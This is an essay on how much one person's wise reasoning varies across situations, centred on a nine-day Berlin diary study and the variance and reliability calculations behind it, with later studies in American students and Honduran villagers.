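# Within-person variability of wise reasoning across situations

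## Wise reasoning and the question it raises for idealized reflection

Psychologists use "wise reasoning" to mean a way of thinking about difficult problems, most of which involve other people. Someone who reasons wisely recognizes the limits of her knowledge, expects circumstances to change, considers the perspectives of the others involved, and looks for an outcome that serves more than her own interest. In *Navigating the Unknown*, a review of the psychology of wisdom, Grossmann and Weststrate describe a field that has moved from portraits of rare wise people to the mental processes behind sound judgment. That shift makes it reasonable to ask how much one person's reasoning varies from day to day, which psychologists have studied with daily diaries and repeated surveys.

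The answer matters outside psychology too. Some moral philosophers hold that the values a person should act on are the ones she would hold after reflecting under good conditions. Anyone who uses that idea has to decide who reflects and in what state of mind.

### Four features and a family quarrel

Logic and arithmetic go a long way when a problem has a single right answer and comes with all the information needed to find it, but many everyday problems have neither. In the handbook chapter *Wise reasoning*, Oakes, Brienza and colleagues call these problems ill-structured, meaning that they involve trade-offs between values, the person lacks facts needed for a decision, and often she isn't sure what would count as a solution. The four features of wise reasoning are ways of coping with these difficulties. The definitions below follow Grossmann and Brienza (2018), *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide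 Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership*.

| Feature | What it means | How it might look |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | Recognizing the limits of one's own knowledge | Double-checking whether one's opinion of the situation might be wrong |
| Recognition of uncertainty and change | Recognizing that circumstances change, with an open mind about the direction | Thinking through several ways in which things may unfold |
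| Perspective-taking | Openness to other viewpoints on the issue | Getting different opinions before coming to a conclusion |
| Integration of viewpoints | Searching for a compromise between the interests at stake | Looking for a solution that satisfies most of them, while accepting that there may be none |

Suppose Ruth lent her brother Daniel $6,000 three years ago, when he opened a café. He has repaid nothing, and on Sunday she hears that he is taking his family to Portugal.

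Ruth can respond to this cleverly but unwisely. She goes back through her messages, finds four times Daniel promised to start paying, and adds the car he borrowed and dented. She concludes that he has always been selfish and writes to him that she wants the full sum by the end of the month. Every item on her list may be true. Grossmann and Brienza describe the same pattern in a marital dispute, where an intelligent but self-focused spouse collects the best evidence for her own side. They class this as confirmation bias and expect it to backfire because it threatens the other person.

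On a better day Ruth notices that she doesn't know who is paying for the holiday, or how the café is doing. She remembers that Daniel earns most of his money in summer, so he may be able to pay in August what he can't pay in March. She considers that he may never have thought of the money as a loan due by a certain date, since their parents once helped her with a deposit and nobody asked for that back. She still wants her money, so she asks him how things stand and suggests a monthly amount that starts after the high season.

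This way of reasoning can lead to different decisions. If Ruth learns that the café is thriving, she may reason wisely and still decide to ask for everything at once. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues use a similar family as an example of human wisdom in *Imagining and building wise machines*. Willa's children are arguing bitterly about money, and she draws on her life experience to tell them to compromise for now and put their relationship first in the long run. Compromise is only a rule of thumb, though, and Willa would question her own advice if she saw one child taking advantage of the other. Checking whether one's usual approach fits the case is a form of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking.

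### From several theories to a common model

The four features come from several earlier accounts of wisdom and mature thought. In the 1970s and 1980s the neo-Piagetians, developmental psychologists who extended Jean Piaget's account of children's reasoning into adulthood, described mature thought as acknowledging other points of view, allowing for change and for more than one outcome, and preferring compromise. Paul Baltes and his colleagues defined wisdom as expert knowledge about life together with strategies for using it, such as recognizing that people differ in their values and that much of life is uncertain. In his 1998 balance theory, Robert Sternberg emphasized balancing one's own interests against those of others and of the wider world, over both the short and the long term.

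Researchers had so many definitions that they could use the same word for different things. In July 2019 a group of them met in Toronto to sort out the confusion, guided by a survey of their colleagues. Igor Grossmann and colleagues published the result, the common wisdom model, in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020). The model has two components.

Perspectival metacognition is monitoring and regulating one's own thinking by taking account of its limits and of other viewpoints. Grossmann and Weststrate describe it as the capacity to recognize the limits of what one knows, coordinate viewpoints, and track uncertainty and change, which nearly restates the four features of wise reasoning. Johnson and colleagues reserve the term for problems in which people have to coordinate several partly incompatible standpoints and cannot simply mark one as correct. Checking a sum for mistakes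 is also metacognition, but it isn't perspectival.

The other component is a set of moral aspirations, which the group names as balancing one's own interests with other people's, pursuing truth, and orienting toward shared humanity. The notes to the Journal Entries podcast episode *The Science of Wisdom by Igor Grossmann* reproduce the passage that lists them.

Lees and Young (2020), in *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind*, doubt that perspectival metacognition can be separated from theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. Grossmann's group had kept the two separate and defined perspectival metacognition as reflection on one's own thinking. In one of the group's examples, a person has to catch a train to bring the rings to a wedding but can get a ticket only by stealing it. A wiser person would consider not only the rule against stealing but also that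 staying behind might be disloyal to his friends. Lees and Young ask how he could see this without imagining how his friends would react. They seem to be right about everyday cases. Ruth, for example, cannot consider how the loan looks to Daniel without guessing what he thinks. The dispute makes little difference to how the four features are scored, however, because perspective-taking is one of them on either view.

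Lees and Young also complain that Grossmann's group left the relation between the two components unclear, which bears more on idealized reflection. If the components are independent, a person could be strong in perspectival metacognition and weak in moral aspirations, and Lees and Young suggest that such a person might be a Machiavellian manipulator. Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom* with a fuller account of how the components relate, and kept both. But the four features still mainly cover metacognition, so a high score reflects how someone thinks about a conflict and may not reflect her aims.

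Glück (2020), in *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life*, accepts the core of the model but would rename it a model of wise reasoning, because wise behavior in the middle of a real conflict also takes emotional skill. Someone who has just discovered a betrayal, for example, has to acknowledge their anger and shame without letting those feelings determine their decision. The narrower label suits the research on variation, in which psychologists mostly measure how people think about a problem rather than what they do about it.

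### How psychologists score it

In one of the two main methods of measuring wise reasoning, trained raters score what people say or write. Baltes and his colleagues gave people a hypothetical dilemma, such as a clash between family and job, and recorded them as they thought aloud about what one might consider and do. Grossmann and colleagues have people read about a conflict between individuals or groups, and an interviewer then asks what will happen next, why, and what should be done. The raters look for signs of each feature of wise reasoning in the answers. Because they judge a performance, the speaker's memory and wish to look good have little chance to distort the score. But the method takes a lot of work. Researchers have to train raters until they agree with one another, and often have to write a new codebook for a new kind of situation, which makes scores hard to compare between studies.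 The method is also hard to use during real conflicts, since people are unlikely to think aloud into a recorder in the middle of an argument.

The other method is to ask people about their own thinking. The crudest version asks whether they agree with general statements such as "I always try to look at all sides of a problem." Oakes and colleagues distrust these statements because nobody knows which situations people have in mind when they answer, and because most people would like to claim they are wise.

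In 2017 Justin Brienza and colleagues introduced the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, a questionnaire that asks people how they reasoned about one specific event. Participants recall a recent conflict with another person, answer questions about its concrete details, including what they thought and felt at the time, and only then report how they reasoned about it. Survey methodologists recommend this kind of guided recall, called event reconstruction, because details of when, where and with whom help people remember the episode itself instead of their general idea of themselves. The scale covers the four features and adds a fifth, taking an outsider's view of the conflict.

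These are still self-reports. According to Oakes and colleagues, scores on the scale agree with raters' scores and are not higher among people who want to make a good impression. That is encouraging, though Brienza and Grossmann, who helped build the scale, also co-wrote the chapter.

The two methods also differ in what people reason about. With a set dilemma, everyone faces the same problem. When people report on their own conflicts, one may describe a divorce and another an argument over a parking space, so a difference between their scores can come from the person, the event, or how that person handles that kind of event.

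A single score cannot show how much someone varies, so researchers collect several. In a diary study, people report on an event from each day for days or weeks. In one nine-day diary study, adults in Berlin reconstructed the most challenging situation of each day and answered questions about how they had reasoned. Experience sampling collects shorter reports on very recent moments, often several times a day, for instance whenever a phone gives a signal. Researchers can also ask people to reconstruct several events in one sitting, or a new one every few months. Experience sampling leaves little time for memory errors, but many everyday moments don't call for wisdom. The conflicts people choose to reconstruct nearly always do, but they may have happened weeks earlier.

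### State and trait

A person's state is how wisely she reasons on one occasion. Her trait is her lasting tendency, which researchers estimate by averaging many of her states. Suppose that Ruth's scores on a five-point scale over five days are 2, 4, 3, 5 and 1, while Daniel scores 3 every day. Both average 3, so by this estimate they are equally wise. But the average describes Ruth poorly, since she scored 5 on the fourth day and 1 on the fifth.

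Glück uses herself as an example. After more than twenty years of research on wisdom, she can answer someone else's difficult problem in a way that raters would probably score as wise. Yet in some family conflicts and pointless meetings, she yells and slams doors, or at least would like to.

Traits and states are compatible. Grossmann and Brienza treat a trait as the whole spread of a person's states, together with her characteristic responses to particular kinds of situation. Ruth may be consistently wise with her colleagues and unwise with Daniel. Psychologists call this kind of regular link between a feature of the situation and a person's state a situational contingency. Theorists disagree about which to emphasize, traits or states. Many philosophers of virtue take humility and open-mindedness to be stable features of character, whereas Lees and Young report that Grossmann's group argues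 that perspectival metacognition is better understood as a state.

### Idealized reflection

People's momentary wishes can be a poor guide to what they care about. On Sunday evening Ruth wants never to see her brother again. A month later, once she had had time to think and knew how the café was doing, she would probably want something else, and most people would take the later wish as better evidence of her values. Idealized reflection generalizes this thought. It is a hypothetical process in which a person or group thinks through what to value under improved conditions, such as more information, more time and a calmer mind. The result serves as a guide to what they value, or to what they ought to value. These are separate claims, and someone can accept one without the other.

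Usually nobody carries the reflection out, so its result depends heavily on how a theorist describes it. The theorist may imagine wise people reflecting, or the people whose values are at issue with better abilities or more time, or those same people in conditions that lead them to reason wisely. If wise people reasoned wisely on nearly every occasion, choosing the person would largely settle how wisely they reason. But Ruth may give different answers on a good day and a bad day about what she and Daniel owe each other, so "whatever Ruth would conclude" does not pick out a single answer. Does it matter whom one imagines reflecting, or under what conditions they reflect?

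## How variation is divided between people and occasions: the nine-day diary study

The benefit of choosing a wise person depends on how much people differ from one another compared with how much each person varies across occasions. Grossmann, Gerlach and Denissen (2016), in *Wise reasoning in the face of everyday life challenges*, compared the two by collecting scores from the same people on nine days.

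### Nine mornings in Berlin

The participants were 152 adults from communities around Berlin, with an average age in the twenties. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Cultivating Wisdom at Work*, a short summary of the study, they first filled in demographic questionnaires in the lab and learned how to keep the diary. Then, every morning for nine days, they received an email with a link to that day's entry. The researchers asked them to reconstruct specific details of a negative experience from the day before and to answer a standard set of questions about their feelings and reactions. If nobody missed a morning, this produced 1,368 reports.

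*Wisdom in Context* (Grossmann, 2017), a review of how wise thinking varies, adds that participants chose each day's most significant challenge, such as a conflict with someone, a stressful situation at work or some other annoyance. The diary therefore mostly captured ordinary problems, and letting participants choose the events makes the results harder to interpret.

The questions covered three facets of wise reasoning. The first was intellectual humility, for which Jarrett's report for the British Psychological Society, *Wisdom is more of a state than a trait* (2016), gives the example of realizing that one couldn't know for sure what the consequences of the incident would be. The second was self-transcendence, which means looking at the event from outside one's own position. The third combined considering other people's perspectives with looking for a compromise. These facets largely overlap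 with the four features of wise reasoning, but perspective-taking and integration are combined into one facet, and the outsider's view is a separate one.

Only the participants scored their reasoning, and what they were scoring is a little unclear. Jarrett says the questions asked how people had handled the event, whereas Grossmann says they asked how people thought when they reflected on it. Someone who shouted at a colleague on Tuesday afternoon could honestly report a humble view of the quarrel on Wednesday morning. The scores probably reflect both to some degree, so they may be a better guide to how people think about their troubles than to how they behave during them.

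### How consistent people were

The researchers correlated participants' scores on each day with their scores on every other day. Across the 36 pairs of days, the average correlation was low, at .20. If a participant scored one standard deviation above the group average on Monday, the best guess from that score alone is that she will score a fifth of a standard deviation above it on Thursday.

They then averaged each person's scores separately for the odd and even days. The two averages correlated at .48, a stability Grossmann calls similar to that of personality constructs. So a person's wise reasoning is partly stable, although a single day's score is a weak measure of the stable part.

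To compare the two kinds of variation, the researchers averaged each participant's scores over the nine days and looked at how much these averages differed between people. They also calculated how far each daily score lay from that participant's own average, and plotted the two distributions together. Grossmann described "at least as much, if not more" variability within the same person across situations as between people. The pattern held for humility, the outsider's view and compromise separately, and for an overall score that estimated what the three have in common.

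Jarrett makes a stronger claim. He writes that differences between people's averages were smaller than the fluctuations within people, and his title calls wisdom more of a state than a trait. The lead researcher was more reserved in a University of Waterloo press release, reprinted by Neuroscience News, where he said the research "does not dismiss that there is a personality component to wisdom." The cautious wording is better because of how the plot was made.

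### What went along with wiser days

Participants reasoned more wisely about events that involved other people than about events that did not. Grossmann reports this difference for intellectual humility, which applies to both kinds of event, so it doesn't seem to come only from facets such as compromise. Someone whose laptop broke would score low on that facet because she has nobody to compromise with. Grossmann suggests that situations with other people may call for more wisdom or may draw attention away from the self, but he doesn't choose between these explanations.

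On days when participants reasoned more wisely than their own average, they also took a bigger-picture view of the event and reported more positive relative to negative emotion. Their feelings were more complex and less reactive. They were less likely to push thoughts of the event away and more likely to reappraise it, which means interpreting it differently to change how they felt about it. They also forgave more readily.

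Few of these links appeared when people were compared with each other. Participants with higher nine-day averages for wise reasoning differed from the others only in some measures of emotional complexity and reappraisal. The diary therefore gives reason to expect people to be more forgiving on days when they reason more wisely than usual, but little reason to expect people who reason more wisely on average to be more forgiving than others.

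Part of this contrast may come from sample size. With 152 people, a correlation between people has to reach about .16 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. If their diaries are complete, the same people supply some 1,200 independent daily deviations, so a correlation within people has to reach only about .06. A weak link between people could easily have been missed when an equally weak one within people was detected.

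The diary study can't establish that reasoning wisely makes people feel better. Jarrett concludes that handling a situation more wisely than usual is beneficial, and the Association for Psychological Science says people had better emotional reactions when they reasoned wisely. But participants reported their reasoning and their feelings in the same entry, so a good mood could have improved both. The event itself could also be responsible. It is easier to be humble and forgiving about a late delivery than about an insult, and a late delivery also hurts less, however well people reason about it.

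Jarrett reports two smaller findings. Among the demographic measures, which included gender and education, only age predicted people's averages, with older participants scoring higher. Scores rose over the nine days, especially on self-transcendence. Jarrett attributes the rise to the reflection that the diary prompted. That may be right, but participants also learned what the questions were about, and without a comparison group we can't tell whether they became wiser or just more familiar with the questionnaire.

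### Splitting a score into parts

The correlation of .20 contains more information than it seems to. To extract it, think of each score as a sum:

score = general average + person + occasion + error

The person part is how far someone's trait lies above or below everyone's average. The occasion part is how far her state on that day lies above or below her own trait. Error is what the measurement adds, for example when she misreads a question or clicks the wrong box. If the three parts are unrelated, their variances add up to the total variance. The variance of the person part is the between-person variance. The variances of the other two make up the within-person variance, since both parts change from day to day.

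The intraclass correlation is the share of the total that lies between people:

intraclass correlation = between-person variance / (between-person variance + within-person variance)

In the earlier example, where Ruth and Daniel had equal averages and only her scores changed, all the variance is within Ruth and the intraclass correlation is 0. If she had scored 4 every day and he had scored 2, all the variance would be between them and the intraclass correlation would be 1. Real data fall between these extremes. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* applies the same formula to 782 students' repeated mood reports and treats any value below .5 as a sign that most of the variance is within people.

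The intraclass correlation is also the expected correlation between two single occasions. A person's scores on Monday and Thursday share only the person part, because the occasion and the error are new each time. The larger the person part is relative to everything else, the more closely the two days agree. The average correlation between days therefore estimates the intraclass correlation, provided that scores spread about equally on every day and the group's average doesn't move much. The rise in scores over the diary breaks the second condition slightly, but even a steady gain of half a standard deviation between the first day and the ninth would account for less than 3 percent of the total variance.

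If the total variance is set to 1, .20 lies between people and .80 within them. The standard deviations are the square roots of these, .45 between people and .89 within people. One person's daily scores therefore vary around their own average about twice as much as people's true averages vary around the group's. Most of the variance is also within people in other estimates, and Oakes and colleagues cite a range of 66 to 94 percent.

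Daily feelings are more consistent than wise reasoning. *Predictors of affect across social contexts*, which pooled existing diary datasets, reports intraclass correlations between .51 and .65 for daily positive and negative feelings and loneliness. One likely reason for the difference is that a mood question refers to the same thing every day, whereas the Berlin diary asked about a new event each time.

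### Why a stable average can come from inconsistent days

The correlation of .20 between single days is consistent with the correlation of .48 between halves of the diary, because averaging several days partly cancels out a person's good and bad days but keeps the stable differences between people. Averaging over nine days reduces the within-person variance from .80 to .80/9, or about .09. The between-person variance stays at .20, so it makes up .20/.29, or 69 percent, of the variance in the averages.

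The general rule is the Spearman-Brown formula, which gives the reliability of an average of *k* measurements when any two of them correlate at *r*:

reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Reliability here means the share of variance in the averages that reflects lasting differences between people. With *r* at .20, reliability grows as follows.

| Days averaged | Reliability of the average |
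|---|---|
| 1 | .20 |
| 4 | .50 |
| 9 | .69 |
| 16 | .80 |
| 36 | .90 |

Psychologists often treat .70 as the lowest acceptable reliability, and nine days of reports fall just short of it. This fits the researchers' advice, reported by Jarrett, that a person would have to be tested on at least nine occasions to gauge their general level of wise reasoning. For decisions about an individual, .80 or .90 would be a more sensible standard, which takes two to five weeks of daily reports.

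The same reasoning predicts how strongly people's odd-day averages should correlate with their even-day averages. Averages over the five odd days have a variance of .20 + .80/5, or .36, and averages over the four even days have a variance of .20 + .80/4, or .40. Dividing the shared variance of .20 by the square root of .36 × .40 gives an expected correlation of .53. The observed correlation was .48. With 152 people, the margin of error around .48 runs from roughly .35 to .60, so the two values agree well.

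Splitting the diary this way also keeps a steady rise in scores from disturbing the comparison, because the odd days and the even days both average out to day five. But every odd day is next to an even one, so if Ruth's quarrel with Daniel lasts from Monday to Thursday, it lowers both of her averages, and she looks consistently unwise when she has only had a bad week. The correlation of .48 is evidence about people's tendencies over nine days, but it can't show whether those tendencies last for years.

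If one person's trait lies a standard deviation above the average and another's lies a standard deviation below it, the second person will still outscore the first on about one day in four, on the usual assumption that scores follow a bell curve. Their nine-day averages will put them in the wrong order about 2% of the time. Someone who wants to choose wise people can therefore identify them by measuring them over enough days, but even a perfect measure of a person's trait would correlate only .45 with their score on a given day.

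### How much of the variation is error

The within-person variance so far includes measurement error. When Ruth misreads a question on Tuesday, her score that day moves away from her average just as it would if she had reasoned differently. The figure of .80 is therefore too high an estimate of how much people's reasoning varies, and we need to know how much of it is error.

The correction depends on the reliability of a single day's score, meaning the share of its variance that isn't error. If reliability is .70, error makes up .30 of the total variance. The between-person share stays at .20, because random errors don't make a person's scores on different days more alike. That leaves .50 for real changes within people, which would still be two and a half times the variation between them.

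The value of .70 is an assumption, and the conclusion depends on it. The table shows what happens at other values.

| Assumed reliability of one day's score | Person | True state | Error | Correlation between two days without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .90 | .20 | .70 | .10 | .22 |
| .70 | .20 | .50 | .30 | .29 |
| .50 | .20 | .30 | .50 | .40 |
| .40 | .20 | .20 | .60 | .50 |
| .20 | .20 | .00 | .80 | 1.00 |

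In the bottom row, each person reasons equally wisely every day, and the average correlation between days is still .20 because the questionnaire is very unreliable. We can't rule this out from the correlation alone.

Other evidence from the diary shows that some of the daily variation is systematic. Random error is unrelated to everything else, so if all the variation were error, wiser days could not have differed from other days in forgiveness or reappraisal, and social events could not have produced higher scores than nonsocial ones. These links are less useful for estimating how much of the variation is systematic, because a passing mood that affected all of someone's answers would also produce some of them.

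In an Austrian study, Judith Glück and her colleagues held interviews on different days with people whom others had nominated as wise, asking about difficult experiences in their past. Grossmann reports that different aspects of wise thinking agreed at .70, but the same people's answers on different days agreed at only .30. If error were the main reason for the poor agreement between days, we would expect the aspects to agree poorly too. The comparison is imperfect, because a rater's general impression of an interview can raise all of its scores together.

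*Eudaemonic Well-Being in Midlife Women* reports a similar result for distress and for the sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others. Women answered single questions about these each day for a week at a time, so the day-to-day variance included error. After correcting for unreliability, the psychologists concluded that most of that variance was true change. Wise reasoning may behave differently, but the result shows that even a crude daily questionnaire can pick up real variation.

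The row at .40 is the important one for the interpretation that people vary more within themselves than they differ from each other. Error would have to make up 60 percent of the variance in a day's scores before true states varied as little as traits do. A scale that unreliable would be unusual, but it isn't impossible for a short diary questionnaire, and the daily reliability of this one deserves more attention than summaries of the study give it.

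### Short scales, habits of answering and chosen events

A diary has to be short, or people stop filling it in. Short scales are noisy for the same reason that single days are, and the Spearman-Brown formula applies to questions as well as days. If one question has a reliability of .40 as a measure of that day's reasoning, three such questions have a reliability of .67 and six have a reliability of .80.

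Researchers can estimate this kind of error by comparing a person's answers to different questions in the same report. If Ruth's answers all rise on Wednesday, something about Wednesday was probably different, but if only one rises, that answer may be a slip. In the study of university students, researchers used a model that accounted for the several questions within each report, so they could estimate reliability within people separately from reliability between people.

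This method can misclassify variation in two ways. If Ruth sleeps badly and gives every question a grumpy answer, her answers agree, so the method counts the drop as a true change in her reasoning. If she is humble about the facts on Wednesday but unwilling to compromise, her answers disagree, and the method may treat a real difference between two facets as error.

People also have habits in how they use a scale, called response styles. Some agree with almost anything, which makes them look consistently wise and inflates the between-person variance. Others tend to choose the ends of the scale, which inflates the within-person variance. If Daniel's and Ruth's reasoning changes equally from day to day, but his answers range from 1 to 5 and hers from 2 to 4, he will seem to vary twice as much. Averaging more days doesn't remove a lasting habit of agreeing, so the reliability of .69 for the nine-day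 average includes whatever that habit contributes. Part of the "trait" could be a lasting way of filling in questionnaires.

A constant desire to look good also adds to the between-person share, as when someone reports humble thoughts every morning because she likes to think of herself as humble. Event reconstruction should reduce this bias, because people find it harder to claim they were calm and balanced after describing in detail how they slammed the phone down.

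The choice of events also affects how the variance is divided, since some events are harder to reason about than others. These differences mostly add to the within-person variance, because each person's events change from day to day. But some people face more difficult events than others. A participant who is going through a divorce may write about it nine times, and its effect on her reasoning would then look like a stable trait.

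### Daily deviations and nine-day averages

The plot of the two distributions can mislead because it compares single daily deviations, each of which contains the full error of one day's questionnaire, with nine-day averages, in which most of the error has cancelled. A noisy scale would spread out the daily deviations much more than the averages. Even in the extreme case from the table, in which nobody's reasoning ever changes, the plot would show wide variation within people and narrower variation between them.

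The plot is also biased in the other direction. The nine-day averages still contain some daily fluctuation, so their variance is .29, compared with a true between-person variance of .20. Each person's average also includes the days being compared with it, which makes the deviations slightly too small, with a variance of .71 instead of .80. The expected standard deviations are therefore .84 for the daily deviations and .54 for the averages, a ratio of about 1.6. The ratio for the underlying quantities, before subtracting error, is 2.

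So the plot understates the within-person share of the variance in scores, but may overstate that share for reasoning itself. Grossmann's "at least as much, if not more" allows for both errors. A model that estimates the between-person variance directly avoids the first, but correcting the second requires a measure of the scale's daily reliability.

### Separating the situation from the person's response to it

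Even without measurement error, the part of a score that varies by occasion combines three things. Some situations may lead nearly everyone to reason better. Others may suit one person and not another, which psychologists call a person-by-situation effect. The rest comes from the person's passing condition, such as tiredness or a bad mood. Someone designing idealized reflection would have reason to match people to problems if the person-by-situation effect is large, and to look after people's sleep and mood before asking them anything if passing conditions have a large effect.

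The diary can't separate the effects of the situation, the person-by-situation combination, passing conditions and error, because each event belongs to one person and one day. To do that, researchers would have to give all participants the same situations, and repeat each one or a close match. Suppose 200 people each reason about the same six conflicts in March and about six closely matched conflicts in May. Differences between people's overall averages then estimate the person effect, and differences between the conflicts' averages estimate the situation effect. If Ruth does unusually badly on the conflict between siblings in March and again on its counterpart in May, that is evidence of a person-by-situation effect. If she does badly only in March, the cause was either a passing condition, such as a bad mood, or error. Her scores on the other five March conflicts help to decide which, since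 a bad mood should lower those too.

Such a study would be demanding for participants, and they would be reasoning about other people's written problems instead of the everyday troubles that make the diary valuable. A compromise would be to ask each person about their own events from fixed categories, such as two quarrels with a relative and two criticisms at work. The events would still differ in severity, but much less than when people can write about anything.

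In 1997, Ursula Staudinger, David Lopez and Paul Baltes had people think aloud about three problems, concerning suicide, the meaning of life and a family matter, and also took 33 measures of individual differences. According to Grossmann, 26 to 56 percent of the variance in each problem's score was unique to that problem, after accounting for those measures and the scores on the other two problems. Scores on the other problems accounted for 7 to 25 percent. Because each person answered each problem only once, the unique variance includes error as well as anything specific to how the person handled that problem. Grossmann adds that the scores mixed knowledge about life with ways of thinking, and that the same raters scored each person on all three problems. A rater who was impressed by someone's answer about suicide may have scored their answer about the family matter more generously too,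 which would make people look more consistent than they are.

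## Studies with other samples and methods

The Berlin diary study covers 152 young adults who answered a short questionnaire about problems they chose themselves. Their reasoning was not very consistent from day to day, which could be typical of people in general or could be due to the sample and questionnaire. Psychologists have made comparable measurements among American students, online workers and Honduran villagers, and their estimates differ considerably depending on the method.

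### American students over three weeks

In *Situation-Based Contingencies Underlying Wisdom-Content Manifestations*, Zachry, Phan and colleagues used a design similar to that of the diary study. Their participants were 111 students in an introductory psychology course at a small private university in the southern United States. They measured only intellectual humility, which they define as being alert to one's intellectual limitations and mistakes and admitting them. They thought the Berlin researchers had measured it poorly, with one question about gathering more information and two about the possible effects of the experience.

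Twice a day for 21 days, the students received a survey by email. It first asked them to think of a challenging situation with another person since the last survey, such as a disagreement or a problem they had to solve. Students who had been in one rated statements about how they had acted, for example that they had been open to criticism of their ideas. The others answered an equally long set of questions about something else, so students could not shorten the survey by reporting no such situation. The students completed 3,045 surveys, and 833 of these included a report on humility, which is seven or eight per student. The prompt may have reduced the number of reports, because it mentioned the time since the last survey but then asked whether such an interaction had happened in the past 60 minutes. A student who had argued with her roommate that morning may not have known how to answer in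 the afternoon.

On the five-point scale, the variance was 0.25 between students and 0.36 within them. So 59 percent of the variance was within persons, and the intraclass correlation was .41, about twice the .20 in the diary study.

That 59 percent includes measurement error, and correcting for it could change the conclusion here. True states would vary no more than traits if error made up only 18 percent of the total variance, whereas in the diary it would have to make up 60 percent. In pilot work, the general version of the scale had an internal consistency of .91, meaning that people's answers to its questions agreed closely. If the daily version was as reliable, true variation within students would account for 50 percent of the variance and variation between them for 41 percent. This supports a more modest claim than the Berlin results do, that the two kinds of variation are about equal,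 with slightly more within students.

Two tables in the accepted manuscript add some doubt. The table with these variances swaps the number of students and the number of reports. Another table, which adds features of the situation to the analysis, shows a larger variance between students (0.31) than within them (0.23). The labels in that table are probably swapped, because adding a few ratings of the situation is very unlikely to have reversed the balance. The researchers' text and their intraclass correlation both agree with the variances in the first table.

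Before the three weeks began, the students also rated themselves in general on the same statements. These ratings correlated at .47 with the average of their daily reports. Zachry and colleagues call this a strong correlation, and it is similar to the .42 to .56 they cite for the Big Five personality traits. But it is weak for finding humble people with a questionnaire. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two in three of the students who rated themselves above the group's average would also be above average in their daily reports. Noise in the daily averages explains little of this mismatch, because an average of seven or eight reports this consistent has a reliability of about .84.

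Students reported less humility the more they saw the situation as a disagreement, and more humility the more moral they thought the other person was. Each extra point on the five-point disagreement rating went with a humility score 0.10 lower, so the full range corresponds to a drop of 0.40, about two-thirds of the standard deviation of a student's reports around her own average. The full range of the morality rating corresponds to a rise of 0.28. Seeing the other person as intelligent or knowledgeable had a similar but statistically marginal link with humility, and likeability and reasonableness had almost none. The students gave all these ratings in the same survey, so their humility may have affected how they saw the situation and the other person. A student who had stayed open to her roommate's view might well remember the conversation as less of a disagreement, and the roommate as a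 better person.

### Three differences of opinion each, in the United States and Honduras

In *Measuring intellectual humility through situated behavior*, Rudnev, Rodriguez de la Rosa and colleagues (2026) sought out people whom psychologists rarely study. They interviewed 2,567 adults face to face in 136 villages in the Copán region of Honduras, where most people live on less than two dollars a day. About 5 percent of the participants had secondary or higher education. The researchers also gave their questionnaire online, in English and Spanish versions, to Hispanic and Latino adults in the United States.

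The researchers prepared the questionnaire with thirty trial interviews in rural Honduras. Villagers found it easier to talk about their own lives than about invented situations, had trouble with numerical ratings, and were uncomfortable with the word "disagreement". The final questionnaire therefore refers to differences of opinion and covers six things a person might have done or thought, such as listening carefully to the other person. Participants answer yes or no to each and, if yes, say whether it was somewhat or very much. Two of the six describe the opposite of humility, such as thinking one's own opinion was worth more, so the researchers could separate humility from a habit of saying yes to everything.

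Each participant recalled three differences of opinion: one freely chosen, one in which they had been wrong and one in which they had been right. The researchers then split the variance shared by the six answers into within-person and between-person parts, which removes much of the measurement error. The within-person share was 74 percent in the English-language sample, 81 percent in the Spanish-language sample and 56 percent in Honduras. The abstract and discussion give a range of 74 to 81 percent for the whole study, but that range fits only the two American samples. The abstract also gives a total of 633 North Americans, but 593 remained, 357 in the English-language sample and 236 in the Spanish-language one, after the researchers removed about half of the online responses as coming from bots or careless participants.

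Rudnev and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why the Hondurans were more consistent: people may answer more consistently in face-to-face interviews, online workers may be a narrower group than a random sample of villagers, and village life may vary less from one situation to the next. The samples differ in all these respects at once, so the study can't show which of them matters. The difference in consistency may also be smaller than it looks. When the researchers scored each event separately, the correlations between pairs of events were .23 to .30 in Honduras and .25 to .32 in the English-language sample. The Hondurans stand out only after the statistical correction for error, which is large enough to raise a correlation from about .27 to .44.

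The instruction to recall one "wrong" and one "right" case can inflate the variability within each person. Suppose Ruth scores 4 in quarrels where she turns out to be wrong and 2 in quarrels where she is right. If she is wrong in one quarrel out of ten, her scores across many quarrels have a variance of 0.36. If a researcher asks for equal numbers of both kinds, the variance is 1.00, although Ruth hasn't changed. The instruction can also shrink the differences between people. Daniel might notice every week that he was wrong, and Ruth only once a year. That would be a lasting difference in humility, and it disappears from the data when each of them has to supply exactly one such case.

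Participants can recall a case for the prompt about being wrong only if they have admitted the mistake, at least to themselves, and admitting mistakes is part of intellectual humility. Some of the extra humility in these cases therefore results from how the prompt selects them.

Participants reported more humility when they had been wrong than when they had been right, with the freely chosen case in between. But the average gap was modest in every sample (0.28, 0.33 and 0.10 on the researchers' scales) and would account for a few percent of the variance at most. The larger effect, if there is one, would come from people reacting differently to being wrong, with some becoming humble and others defensive. Scores did vary most in the "wrong" cases. To measure the full effect, researchers would need two freely chosen disagreements from each person, but this design provides only one.

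Other features of the design should instead make each participant's answers more alike than reports from separate days. Participants described all three events in one sitting, so they were in the same mood and, in Honduras, facing the same interviewer.

In Honduras, women reported slightly less humility than men. But women were also more likely to recall a disagreement with someone of lower status, such as a child, and people reported more humility when they recalled disagreeing with a superior. Once the researchers took the other person's status into account, the difference between women and men was no longer significant, so it largely reflected whom they had disagreed with. Some of the variance that studies attribute to lasting differences between individuals could likewise reflect whom those individuals disagree with.

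The other result comes from the English-language sample, who also completed the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale about their freely chosen case. Humility in that case correlated at .53 with considering other viewpoints and at .32 with recognizing the limits of one's knowledge. Humility scores from a different event did not show these correlations. The two questionnaires thus measured something specific to that quarrel, which is hard to explain if the variation between events is only noise. The correlations also suggest that the six items measure openness toward the other person more than private doubts about one's own knowledge, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

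### A longer questionnaire and a gap of two years

The situated scale has the highest internal consistency, about .90. Brienza, Kung and colleagues developed it in *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance* with several samples, mostly American online workers. They started with 46 questions about how people had reasoned in a recent conflict and kept 21.

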